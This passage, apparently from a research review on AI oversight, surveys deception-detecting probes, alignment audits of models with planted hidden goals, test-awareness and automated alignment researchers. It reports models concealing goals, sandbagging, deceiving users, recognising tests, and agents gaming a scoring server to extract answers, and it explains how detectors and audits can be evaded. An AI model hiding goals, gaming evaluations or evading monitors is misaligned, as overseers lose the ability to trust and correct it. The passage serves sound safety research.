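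The critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. In one of the pairings without a gain, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

A wide gap in problem-solving ability was not an obstacle. Gemini 3 Flash gained a lot even though it could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, against 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to settle the matter. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they add tests on mathematics and conclude that the judge must be above some threshold of capability. The threshold must depend on the task, since a judge that could solve 59% of the programming problems got no help from its critic.

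Stronger helpers can narrow the gap a good deal, at least where a judge can check a specific objection. But the critic in these tests was as capable as the model it criticised. In nested oversight the trusted helper comes from the previous generation, so it may be worse at finding faults. Developers could use the new model as its own critic, but they would be relying on a system they don't yet trust.

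## Detectors that read deception from a model's internal activity

A detector that reads a new model's internal activity doesn't have to rely on anything the model writes. It is also a narrow tool with no aims of its own. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the catastrophic-risk researcher Carl Shulman gave a reason to expect such tools to work.

### Shulman's argument

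A misaligned AI waiting for a safe moment to put a backdoor into some code has to tell a real opportunity from a test. Shulman therefore argues that "the knowledge is present in the system" and that training might bring it out. Overseers can ask the AI in what circumstances a copy of it would lie or plant a backdoor, put a copy in those circumstances, and reward the AI if its answer turns out to be right. He points out that no human conspiracy has had to survive constant pressure on its members to expose it.

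Overseers might also alter the internal activity. If the AI looks for some sign that a situation is real, and overseers find how it represents having seen that sign, they can switch that representation on and see whether the AI misbehaves.

The argument assumes that the AI knows it is misaligned and that training works as intended. Shulman thinks an AI carrying out an elaborate plot would probably know it is misaligned, though he allows for a kind of doublethink. He thinks an AI could hide its abilities even while training directly rewarded it for using them, but he considers this relatively unlikely.

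The knowledge must also take a form that outsiders can find. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind question whether it does. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play a particular kind of attack even though no part of the program represents it. A model's deceptions might likewise have no common internal cause. Finding out requires experiments, and most of these use linear probes.

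### How a linear probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each word or part of a word, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input.

1. Researchers collect examples of the model being honest and being dishonest, and label each one.
2. They run the model on the examples and record the activations at one layer.
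3. They fit a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for dishonest text and low for honest text.
4. They score some ordinary, harmless replies, averaging the sum over the words of each reply, and set a threshold that only 1% of these replies exceed.
5. They score new replies in the same way and flag any that exceed the threshold.

For activations h₁ to h_d, the score of one word is:

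score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The probe consists only of the weights w and the constant b. Computing the score takes almost no compute compared with running the model, so a developer can check every reply.

### A strong result and its correction

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known results in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained a probe on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Their training data paired simple factual statements with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probe in scenarios where the model deceived without being instructed to, according to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026). In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, against company policy, its boss asks whether it had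 inside information.

The probe caught 96% of the deceptive replies in a set of role-play scenarios, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work and could match this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual words, pooled across replies, instead of from the average score of each reply. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%.

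A probe that catches nearly three-quarters of lies is still useful, but it misses more than one in four instead of one in 25. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable, and that small choices, such as which layer to read, could greatly change the share of lies caught.

### Other kinds of lie

Early work suggested that lies have a common signature. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, asked a model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and fed the answers to a simple classifier. They trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5 lying about facts on request, yet it also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie and on lies told in a sales setting. This detector uses the model's answers rather than its activations, but its success gave hope that both kinds of detector would work on new kinds of lie.

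Later tests have been less encouraging. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the collection sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by the kind of belief the lie concerns. Detectors often failed on types of lies they had not been trained on, particularly when the transcript alone wasn't enough to identify the lie.

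Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as probes on one type of lie and tested them on others. They report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.99 on the type of lie used in training, where the instructions told the model to deceive, and 0.67 on new types. When models gave wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful, the probes did no better than chance on two of the models.

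Training the probes on more examples made their results on new types of lie slightly worse on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to lie. In support of this, the Llama probe's performance fell least on a type of lie in which the instructions can also tell the model to lie.

Cooney and colleagues studied lies that come from training, which are closer to what people fear from a scheming system. They built 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers give a fault in order to study it. One acts on a belief that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 50%.

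| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

Part of the loss comes from thresholds that no longer fit. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so they kept some ability to rank lies above honest replies. But when Cooney and colleagues instructed the model to tell the lie about gender instead of training it to, the "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 85%. Training seems to have changed how the lie appeared in the activations, or whether it appeared there at all.

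The best results so far are in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put together 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and trained probes on up to about 153,000 of them. Their more elaborate probes read several layers and many words at once. In their main test, an AI agent does a task for a user while secretly following an instruction to do something else. After each step, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's score for "No" with its score for "Yes".

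The researchers' best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest AI monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger at a strict threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms. At that threshold, on the largest Qwen model, one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor using the model Kimi K3. The researchers set the thresholds on the test data, so all the detectors would probably do somewhat worse in real use.

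Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes also did well on most of the model organisms that the earlier probes had failed on. This suggests that much of the earlier failure came from training on narrow data and probing only a single layer. However, measuring how strongly the model itself leaned towards admitting or denying the lie worked about as well across these organisms, so the probes' advantage there is doubtful.

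One model organism steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies it. The probe caught 94% of these denials, with 2% false alarms. When the model gave the same denial to users of the free version, whom it doesn't steer, the probe flagged only 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, Shulman's condition fails in that setting, because an overseer posing as a free user would be looking for knowledge that isn't active. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that probes often fail in a related case, when a model plays a character with false beliefs.

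### Larger models

A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so each new generation of models needs a new probe. Iterative alignment therefore depends on whether probes detect deception better or worse as models become more capable.

Detectors seem to get better at catching lies that models are instructed to tell as the models become more capable. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and all their detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Hollinsworth and colleagues found the same trend for almost every probe in two families of models. Nobody has yet shown that the trend holds for lies that come from training.

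*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes were nearly perfect on clean data at every size, but changes in writing style lowered their performance more on larger models, and reduced it to chance on the largest. Different types of deception also had less similar internal representations in larger models, which would make it harder to build a single detector for all of them in later generations.

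Developers could estimate how well a probe would work on their next model before they build it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits formulas to probe performance on the smaller models in a family and uses them to predict performance on a larger one, recording each prediction before the measurement. If a probe did much worse than predicted, that would be an early warning that checking had begun to fall behind capability. The formulas apply only to kinds of behaviour for which researchers have labelled examples.

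### How anyone knows which replies are lies

To test a detector, researchers need replies they know are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have the right examples. The danger lies in strategic deception, where a system tries to make someone believe something false to get a result, but much of what researchers label as deception has a simpler explanation. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without any idea of what they believe, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise have learned a reflex.

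Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In a test called MASK, a model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. It was probably writing fiction, and an author who writes a lying character is not trying to fool the reader. The same may be true of models in the insider-trading test.

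An instruction can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, although it readily gave up the MASK roles. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it was mistaken rather than lying.

One way around this, used by Hollinsworth and colleagues, is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever the model's reason for making them. In their training data, the false statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the label doesn't depend on what a particular model knows. Because the probes target false statements, they do not aim to catch deception by true but misleading ones.

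Another approach is to train a belief into a model and check that it has taken hold. Cooney and colleagues asked their gender organisms to translate into French a sentence in which the speaker's gender affects the grammar. Across a range of such indirect questions, the better of their two base models used the belief in 78% of cases, which is good evidence that it had learned more than a fixed response. But a researcher who can show that a model holds a hidden belief has already detected the lie by some other means. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. Because of it, every test set leaves out the lies that no existing method can find, which are the ones a new detector would be most useful for.

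### One lie in ten thousand

If deception is rare, most of a detector's alarms would be false, even if it performs as well in use as in the original 2025 results. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and the detector catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million replies, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,999 honest ones, so only about 0.9% of the flagged replies would be deceptive.

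| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, fewer than one in 100. For half to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives are likely to be a problem in real deployments.

The flags are still useful. A human team that reads only the flagged replies reads about 1% of the total and sees 95% of the lies. At five minutes a reply, that takes about 840 hours, or a week for 21 people. A second detector could greatly reduce this work, but shared mistakes would remove most of the benefit, as they do with majority voting in amplification. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 190 replies would set off both detectors, and 90 of those would be lies. If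 the two shared one false alarm in ten, more than 1,000 replies would set off both, and only about 8% would be lies.

The team can also check the overall flag rate. If a new model lied in 1% of its replies, the rate would rise from 1% to about 1.9%, which would stand out in a large sample even though half the flags were false. But if the model lied in only one reply in 10,000, a sample of a million replies would contain about 94 more flags than the expected 10,000, which is less than the usual random variation of about 100. The team would also need to know the false-alarm rate for an honest version of the same model.

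When a probe correctly detects deception, people still have to work out why the model lied and correct it. The probe may not help with that, since *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that what detects deception can differ from what controls it. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal". They think detectors could more plausibly supply clues for a wider investigation, such as one by AI auditors that search a model for a hidden goal.

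### When the model adapts to the detector

All these figures come from models that weren't trained to get past the detector. Patel asked Shulman whether someone who gets a shock whenever a lie detector goes off wouldn't just learn to control his heartbeat. Training a model against a detector can likewise teach it to evade the detector rather than to be honest.

Shulman replied that people can learn to control the bodily signs a polygraph measures, and that researchers can test whether lie detectors for AI have the same weakness. They can train models to tell harmless lies in front of a detector and see whether it stops working. If it does, governments have a reason to hold development back, and researchers know they need a sturdier detector.

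This is a sensible test, but passing it would not prove that a detector is reliable. Cooney and colleagues, who left such pressure out of their own tests, note that an outside team has far less computing power and data than a company training a leading model. A detector might withstand the pressure the team can apply and still fail under the company's. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise the test and behave differently during it.

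The usual answer is to keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the finished model. Training then gives the model no direct feedback about what those detectors measure. If the model passes the detector used in training but fails the one held back, it may have adapted to the first.

The protection this gives depends on how different the detectors are. Two probes that rely on the same signal tend to fail together, even if training used only one.

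Repeated use also weakens a detector that the developer has kept out of training. Suppose it misses a deceptive model one time in ten, and the developer retrains after every failed check. If retraining never removes the deception and each result is independent of the last, the chance that a deceptive model passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The developer has used the detector to choose which model to keep, even though no one trained the model on it. To avoid this, the developer has to find the cause of each failed check and keep some detectors in reserve that have played no part in earlier decisions. Both take time, and the developer has to repeat them for every generation of models.

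## AI auditors that search a model for a hidden goal

When a detector flags a reply, somebody still has to find out why the model gave it. Developers do this with an alignment audit, in which auditors look broadly for unintended behaviour by questioning the model, searching its training data and studying its internal activity. Researchers test how well audits work by playing auditing games. One team gives a model a fault, usually training the model to hide it, and a second team tries to find the fault.

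### Four teams and one hidden goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, the aim of getting high scores from its reward model, which stands in for human judgement during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later repeated the work on the open model Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

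1. The researchers train the model on invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models. One supposed bias is a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish.
2. They train it to exploit these biases, leaving out five.
3. They train it to keep its aim secret under questioning.

The replicated model also exploited the five biases left out of the second stage, so it had learned something more general than a list of specific behaviours. Secrecy also served the model's hidden goal, because one of the 52 biases is that reward models give very low scores to replies admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

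According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of the four teams had the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and samples of its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed despite a lot of effort. Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend a few days on such audits. An unsigned summary, *Methodology and findings on detecting hidden misalignment in AI models*, reports that one researcher needed only 90 minutes, but that figure is unconfirmed.

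The auditors could use several methods, including searching the training data for the documents about biases. Some used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to switch on for a recognisable topic. Certain features switched on when the model's computation involved its hidden goal, even in answers to harmless questions.

Another method exploited a gap in the training, which had taught the model not to reveal the secret when it wrote as the assistant. When auditors had the model write the user's next message instead, it revealed the secret in 1.2% of samples. That rate is low, but auditors can easily draw many samples. An auditor who draws 300 has about a 97% chance of getting at least one that reveals the secret, though she still has to notice it among the rest.

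In the replication, the same method almost never worked once the model had learned to conceal its goal. The researchers found a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, but it was also active on text about chemistry, and they don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the goal. A method that exposes one model can therefore fail on another with the same goal and slightly different training.

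Full access isn't always enough either. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had auditors examine five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions. The auditors could talk to the models, study their internals and train them further, but could not reliably identify the ones that did this. Deliberate failure can look just like inability, whereas a model that flatters its reward model leaves traces in its answers. In iterative alignment, a developer that can't recognise deliberate failure may underestimate how capable its next generation is, and so how good its checking has to be.

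### AI takes over the auditor's work

Human auditors are few, and they can't replay an auditing game once they know the model's hidden goal. Researchers can rerun an AI auditor on the same game as often as they like, because each run starts without knowledge of the goal.

OpenAI had already tried AI reviewers on a smaller task in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). It trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT, and reviewers with the critic's help did better than unaided reviewers 60% of the time. The critic also invented faults, but a person working with it reported fewer of them than the critic did alone. In some later experiments, such as those by Elasky and colleagues, critics had to persuade a weaker judge. An auditor has a harder job than these critics because it must investigate a whole model without knowing what kind of fault to look for.

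Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI agents from 2025 that do parts of this work.

| Agent | Task | Success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden goal in the model from the four-team game | 13% alone, 42% when many agents pool their findings | Sticks to its first ideas |
| Evaluation agent | Write a test for a behaviour that a researcher names | 88% of runs told models with the behaviour from models without it | Subtle or rare behaviours |
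| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations at once and look for anything worrying | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours | Leaves people many transcripts to read |

The investigator had tools like those of the successful human teams, including a search of the training data and interpretability tools, both of which Anthropic found to be key to winning. All three human teams with that access succeeded, so even the investigator's pooled result falls short of theirs. Pooling also helped less than it might have. If single agents succeed 13% of the time and do so independently, at least one of ten will find the goal in about 75% of cases, but somebody then has to recognise the right answer among ten reports, nine of which may be wrong. Anthropic also developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so its score on an unfamiliar model could well be lower.

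### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool of the same name that tests how a model behaves in many invented situations. A researcher writes a short instruction for the auditor, an AI agent that sets up the scene, invents software for the target model to use and talks with the model over many turns. In one scenario, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator, and files in the scenario show that managers shut down AI systems that recommend expensive treatments. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A second model, the judge, scores each conversation on 36 scales, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

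For the release, Anthropic ran 111 of these instructions on 14 leading models. Some deceived users, undermined oversight or helped with misuse. Some tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing, occasionally when the company was only dumping clean water into the ocean, so they may have thought they were in a story and played along. These results don't give a success rate for the auditor, because nobody knows how many faults the 14 models have.

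Petri still depends on people to come up with scenarios, because Anthropic found that current models are poor at inventing realistic ones, though good at producing variations on a scenario that a person has written. As a judge, GPT-5 rated itself and two other OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, and Anthropic reports slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. Under iterative alignment, the judge would normally belong to the same family as the model it judges.

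Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to its post *Donating open source Petri*. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Results from a single game are weak evidence of how an auditor would do on other faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

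Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers taught it through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. Models taught through documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this second step and about 2% after the stronger method, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work.

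The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then lists ten guesses. Another model checks whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. With each set of tools, the auditor makes 16 attempts at each of the 56 models, or 896 attempts per set.

The special prompting methods in the table make the model write the user's next message, continue plain text, or finish a reply that the auditor has started.

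| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and one special prompting method | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Conversation and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The prompting methods didn't help the auditor until another model used them on its behalf. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text method, the auditor never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent, and they found it in other forms too. One model grows much more peppy as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but auditors mistook it for a habit of agreeing with users. The steered models reported faults they didn't have, and auditors followed these false leads.

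Tools that read the model's internals helped in some cases. One model argues against AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. Using conversation alone, the auditor identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts on one version of the model. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because the features pointed it to AI policy as a topic to ask about. But the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts without access to the internals when a second model wrote varied prompts.

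Every tool worked less well on the models that were best at concealment. Averaged across all tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on models taught through documents with the weaker secrecy training, and 22.2% of the time on models taught through conversations with the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The scoring is also generous. An auditor gets ten guesses and knows there is something to find. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often an auditor would report a hidden goal in a model that has none. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include models that were not saboteurs. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models and correctly identified the three that would sabotage Anthropic.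 Someone who knew there were three and guessed would be right one time in ten. The result is encouraging, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

### Planted goals and goals that arise in training

The models in these games are model organisms, in which researchers plant a fault to study, roughly as biologists study fruit flies. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment methods, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that they provide "a testing ground for iteration". Researchers need the planted fault because it gives them a known answer to check an audit against.

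A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a finished model further on a single subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small part of the model in ways that are easy to read. A goal that developed gradually over the whole of training might be spread more widely through the model, and the training data might contain no documents describing it. Searching the training data worked well in the four-team game partly because the model had learned its goal from documents about that goal.

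Planted goals may be harder to find than accidental ones in one respect, because researchers train the models to resist questioning. A model that acquired a bad goal by accident might admit to it, but this is less likely if secrecy serves the goal, as it did in the four-team game.

Auditing agents have found at least some behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several such habits in the Claude 4 models, including a tendency to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". Models show this tendency openly, so the finding is stronger evidence that auditors can detect open faults than that they can detect scheming.

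### When the model recognises the audit

Petri and most of the other methods assess a model by its behaviour during an audit. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported in September 2025 that a model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run.

Many small details reveal that a conversation comes from an AI auditor. Anthropic compared messages that Petri's auditors wrote as users with messages from real users. The auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked nearly six times as many questions. Some of their scenarios were dated before the target's training data ended, so a model could have worked out that they weren't real.

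In *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic tried to make the tests more convincing by rewriting the instructions with more realistic detail and adding a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which models recognised a test by a median of 47.3%. A reduction of that size would take a model that voiced suspicion in 20% of conversations down to about 10.5%.

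Anthropic made the temptations less obvious by moving them later in the conversation and surrounding them with routine material, but some models then missed them altogether. A model that misses a temptation gets a clean score without having resisted it.

The measure also counts only suspicion that a model puts into words. Anthropic expects more realistic tests to also reduce how often models recognise a test without saying so, but has no firm evidence of how much. If developers keep revising their tests until models stop remarking on them, some of the final tests may be ones that models still recognise but don't mention.

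This makes it hard to interpret the progress that Petri 2.0 recorded. Newer models scored better than their predecessors on most measures of alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 the best. But recent Claude models also voiced suspicion that they were being tested much more often than Gemini 3 Pro, which did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The higher scores may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Searching the training data avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require the model to believe a scenario is real. Studying the model's internals also helps, though its activations may differ when it recognises a test.

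### Does a stronger model make a better auditor?

To see whether auditing improves with the auditor, researchers have to change the auditor and keep the audited models the same. Anthropic tested five auditors this way for the first version of Petri: OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its own Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. It could not say with confidence that any was better than the rest. GPT-5 seemed to do best on Claude Sonnet models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target about 10% of the time. With an earlier set of instructions, o4-mini drew out much more misbehaviour than the others, so the wording of the instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

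This is weak evidence against improvement. All five auditors date from about the same time, and their scores measure the misbehaviour they elicited rather than the number of real faults they found. An auditor can raise its score by pushing the target harder, without revealing anything true about the target.

The clearest gains so far came from organising the same auditor's work better. Pooling raised the investigator's success rate from 13% to 42%, and varied prompts raised Haiku's from 35.5% to as much as 58.0%. Developers can't count on repeating these gains with every generation, and varied prompts hardly helped with the models that were best at hiding their goals. Stronger auditors would probably do better, since not using a useful tool and misreading plain evidence are failures of competence. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between tool and agent may narrow as agents become more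 capable, but they tested only one auditor model.

All 56 models are public, so anyone can now test older and newer auditors on them with the same tools. A rising success rate would be the first good evidence that auditors improve from one generation to the next. But it would only show that they were getting better at auditing copies of a 2024 model, while a developer has to audit a new and more capable model each time.

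## AI systems as alignment researchers

An auditor looks for faults in a model that somebody else has trained. Working out how to remove those faults is a separate job that people have mostly done. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates alignment experiments. If such agents work well, each generation of models can add to the research that keeps the next one aligned, and progress depends less on the number of human researchers.

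### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align stronger systems step by step.

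The first automated researcher must itself be aligned. OpenAI proposed to train it with help from AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, and to study how models generalise from what people teach them to tasks that people can't judge. The team would then automatically search the model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

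A 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP describes the goal as a "trustworthy" human-level researcher. Making it trustworthy is most of the difficulty. People have some chance of judging a researcher no smarter than they are, and the plan relies on this to avoid Good's circle. OpenAI also set itself a strict standard, under which solving the problem included convincing other researchers that it was solved.

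OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team never received it. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips. One person said the company had never settled whether the promise meant 20% or 5% in each of the four years.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had also left by August, according to Fortune (2024). The team's end is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but hardly any evidence about whether the plan could work, because the team lasted less than a year. Leike and Kirchner later pursued the same idea at Anthropic.

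### Weak-to-strong generalisation

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) reports the team's best-known experiment, which tested whether a strong model can learn to do better than its weak teacher. A small model stood in for the human overseer, and a larger one for a system smarter than people. Amplification and debate, by contrast, try to make the overseer stronger.

1. Researchers train the weak model on correct answers to a task.
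2. The weak model labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
3. The strong model trains on these imperfect labels.
4. A second copy of the strong model trains on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, the best that researchers expect the strong model to do.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

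Suppose the weak model gets 70% of answers right and the strong ceiling is 90%. A strong model that scores 80% after learning from the weak labels has recovered 10 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.5. Its PGR would be 0 if it scored 70%, the same as the weak model, and −0.2 if it scored 66%.

A strong student model may avoid some of its teacher's mistakes instead of copying them all, because it often has some grasp of the task from its earlier training. Labels that are right 70% of the time may then be enough to show it which task people want done.

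In 2023 experiments, strong models trained by weaker ones usually outperformed their teachers, but ordinary training left them well short of their full ability. When training also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks after learning from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2.

Researchers need to know the correct answers to calculate PGR, so they can use it to compare methods on today's models but not on a model whose work people can't check. People also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring answers that sound confident, and a strong model might learn these as easily as it learns the truth. A small model's mistakes may not be a good substitute for human mistakes.

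### Nine agents improve on the human result

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods for the weak-to-strong problem. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, but the agents shared findings on a forum and copied each other's code. When an agent submitted predictions, a remote server returned the PGR.

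The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. With the weak score and ceiling from the earlier example, that would correspond to an increase in the student's score from 74.6% to 89.4%.

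Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still got almost three times the human result. A fixed workflow also held them back. Without one, they tested an idea in a small experiment before using a lot of computing time on it.

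The researchers had expected some of the AI systems' ideas to fail. One method compares the strong model's internal representations of the examples. If examples with similar representations have the same weak label, that label is more likely to be right. The student then trains on the half of the examples that score best on this and similar signs. This method had a PGR of 0.75.

The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods, while the two people tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked and see the score each time, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

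Some agents cheated outright. For the five examples they were least sure of, agents changed one answer at a time, resubmitted their predictions, and learned the correct answer from the change in score. On mathematics problems, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

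Tests on new problems are therefore better evidence than the score of 0.97. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, and the programming result was still double the human one. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming, because it relied on the student's first guesses, which were poor there.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could be chance. They suspect that their way of eliciting the model's own preferences was too simple. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the best method has not been tested this way. The trial is too small to show that such methods fail on large models, but it gives no reason to think they work.

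Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because solving it would help with other problems. Most alignment research has no single score that an agent can try to raise. If weak-to-strong methods worked in general, people could use them to train agents to judge such research, even where human judgement is only a rough guide.

### Agents that repair other models

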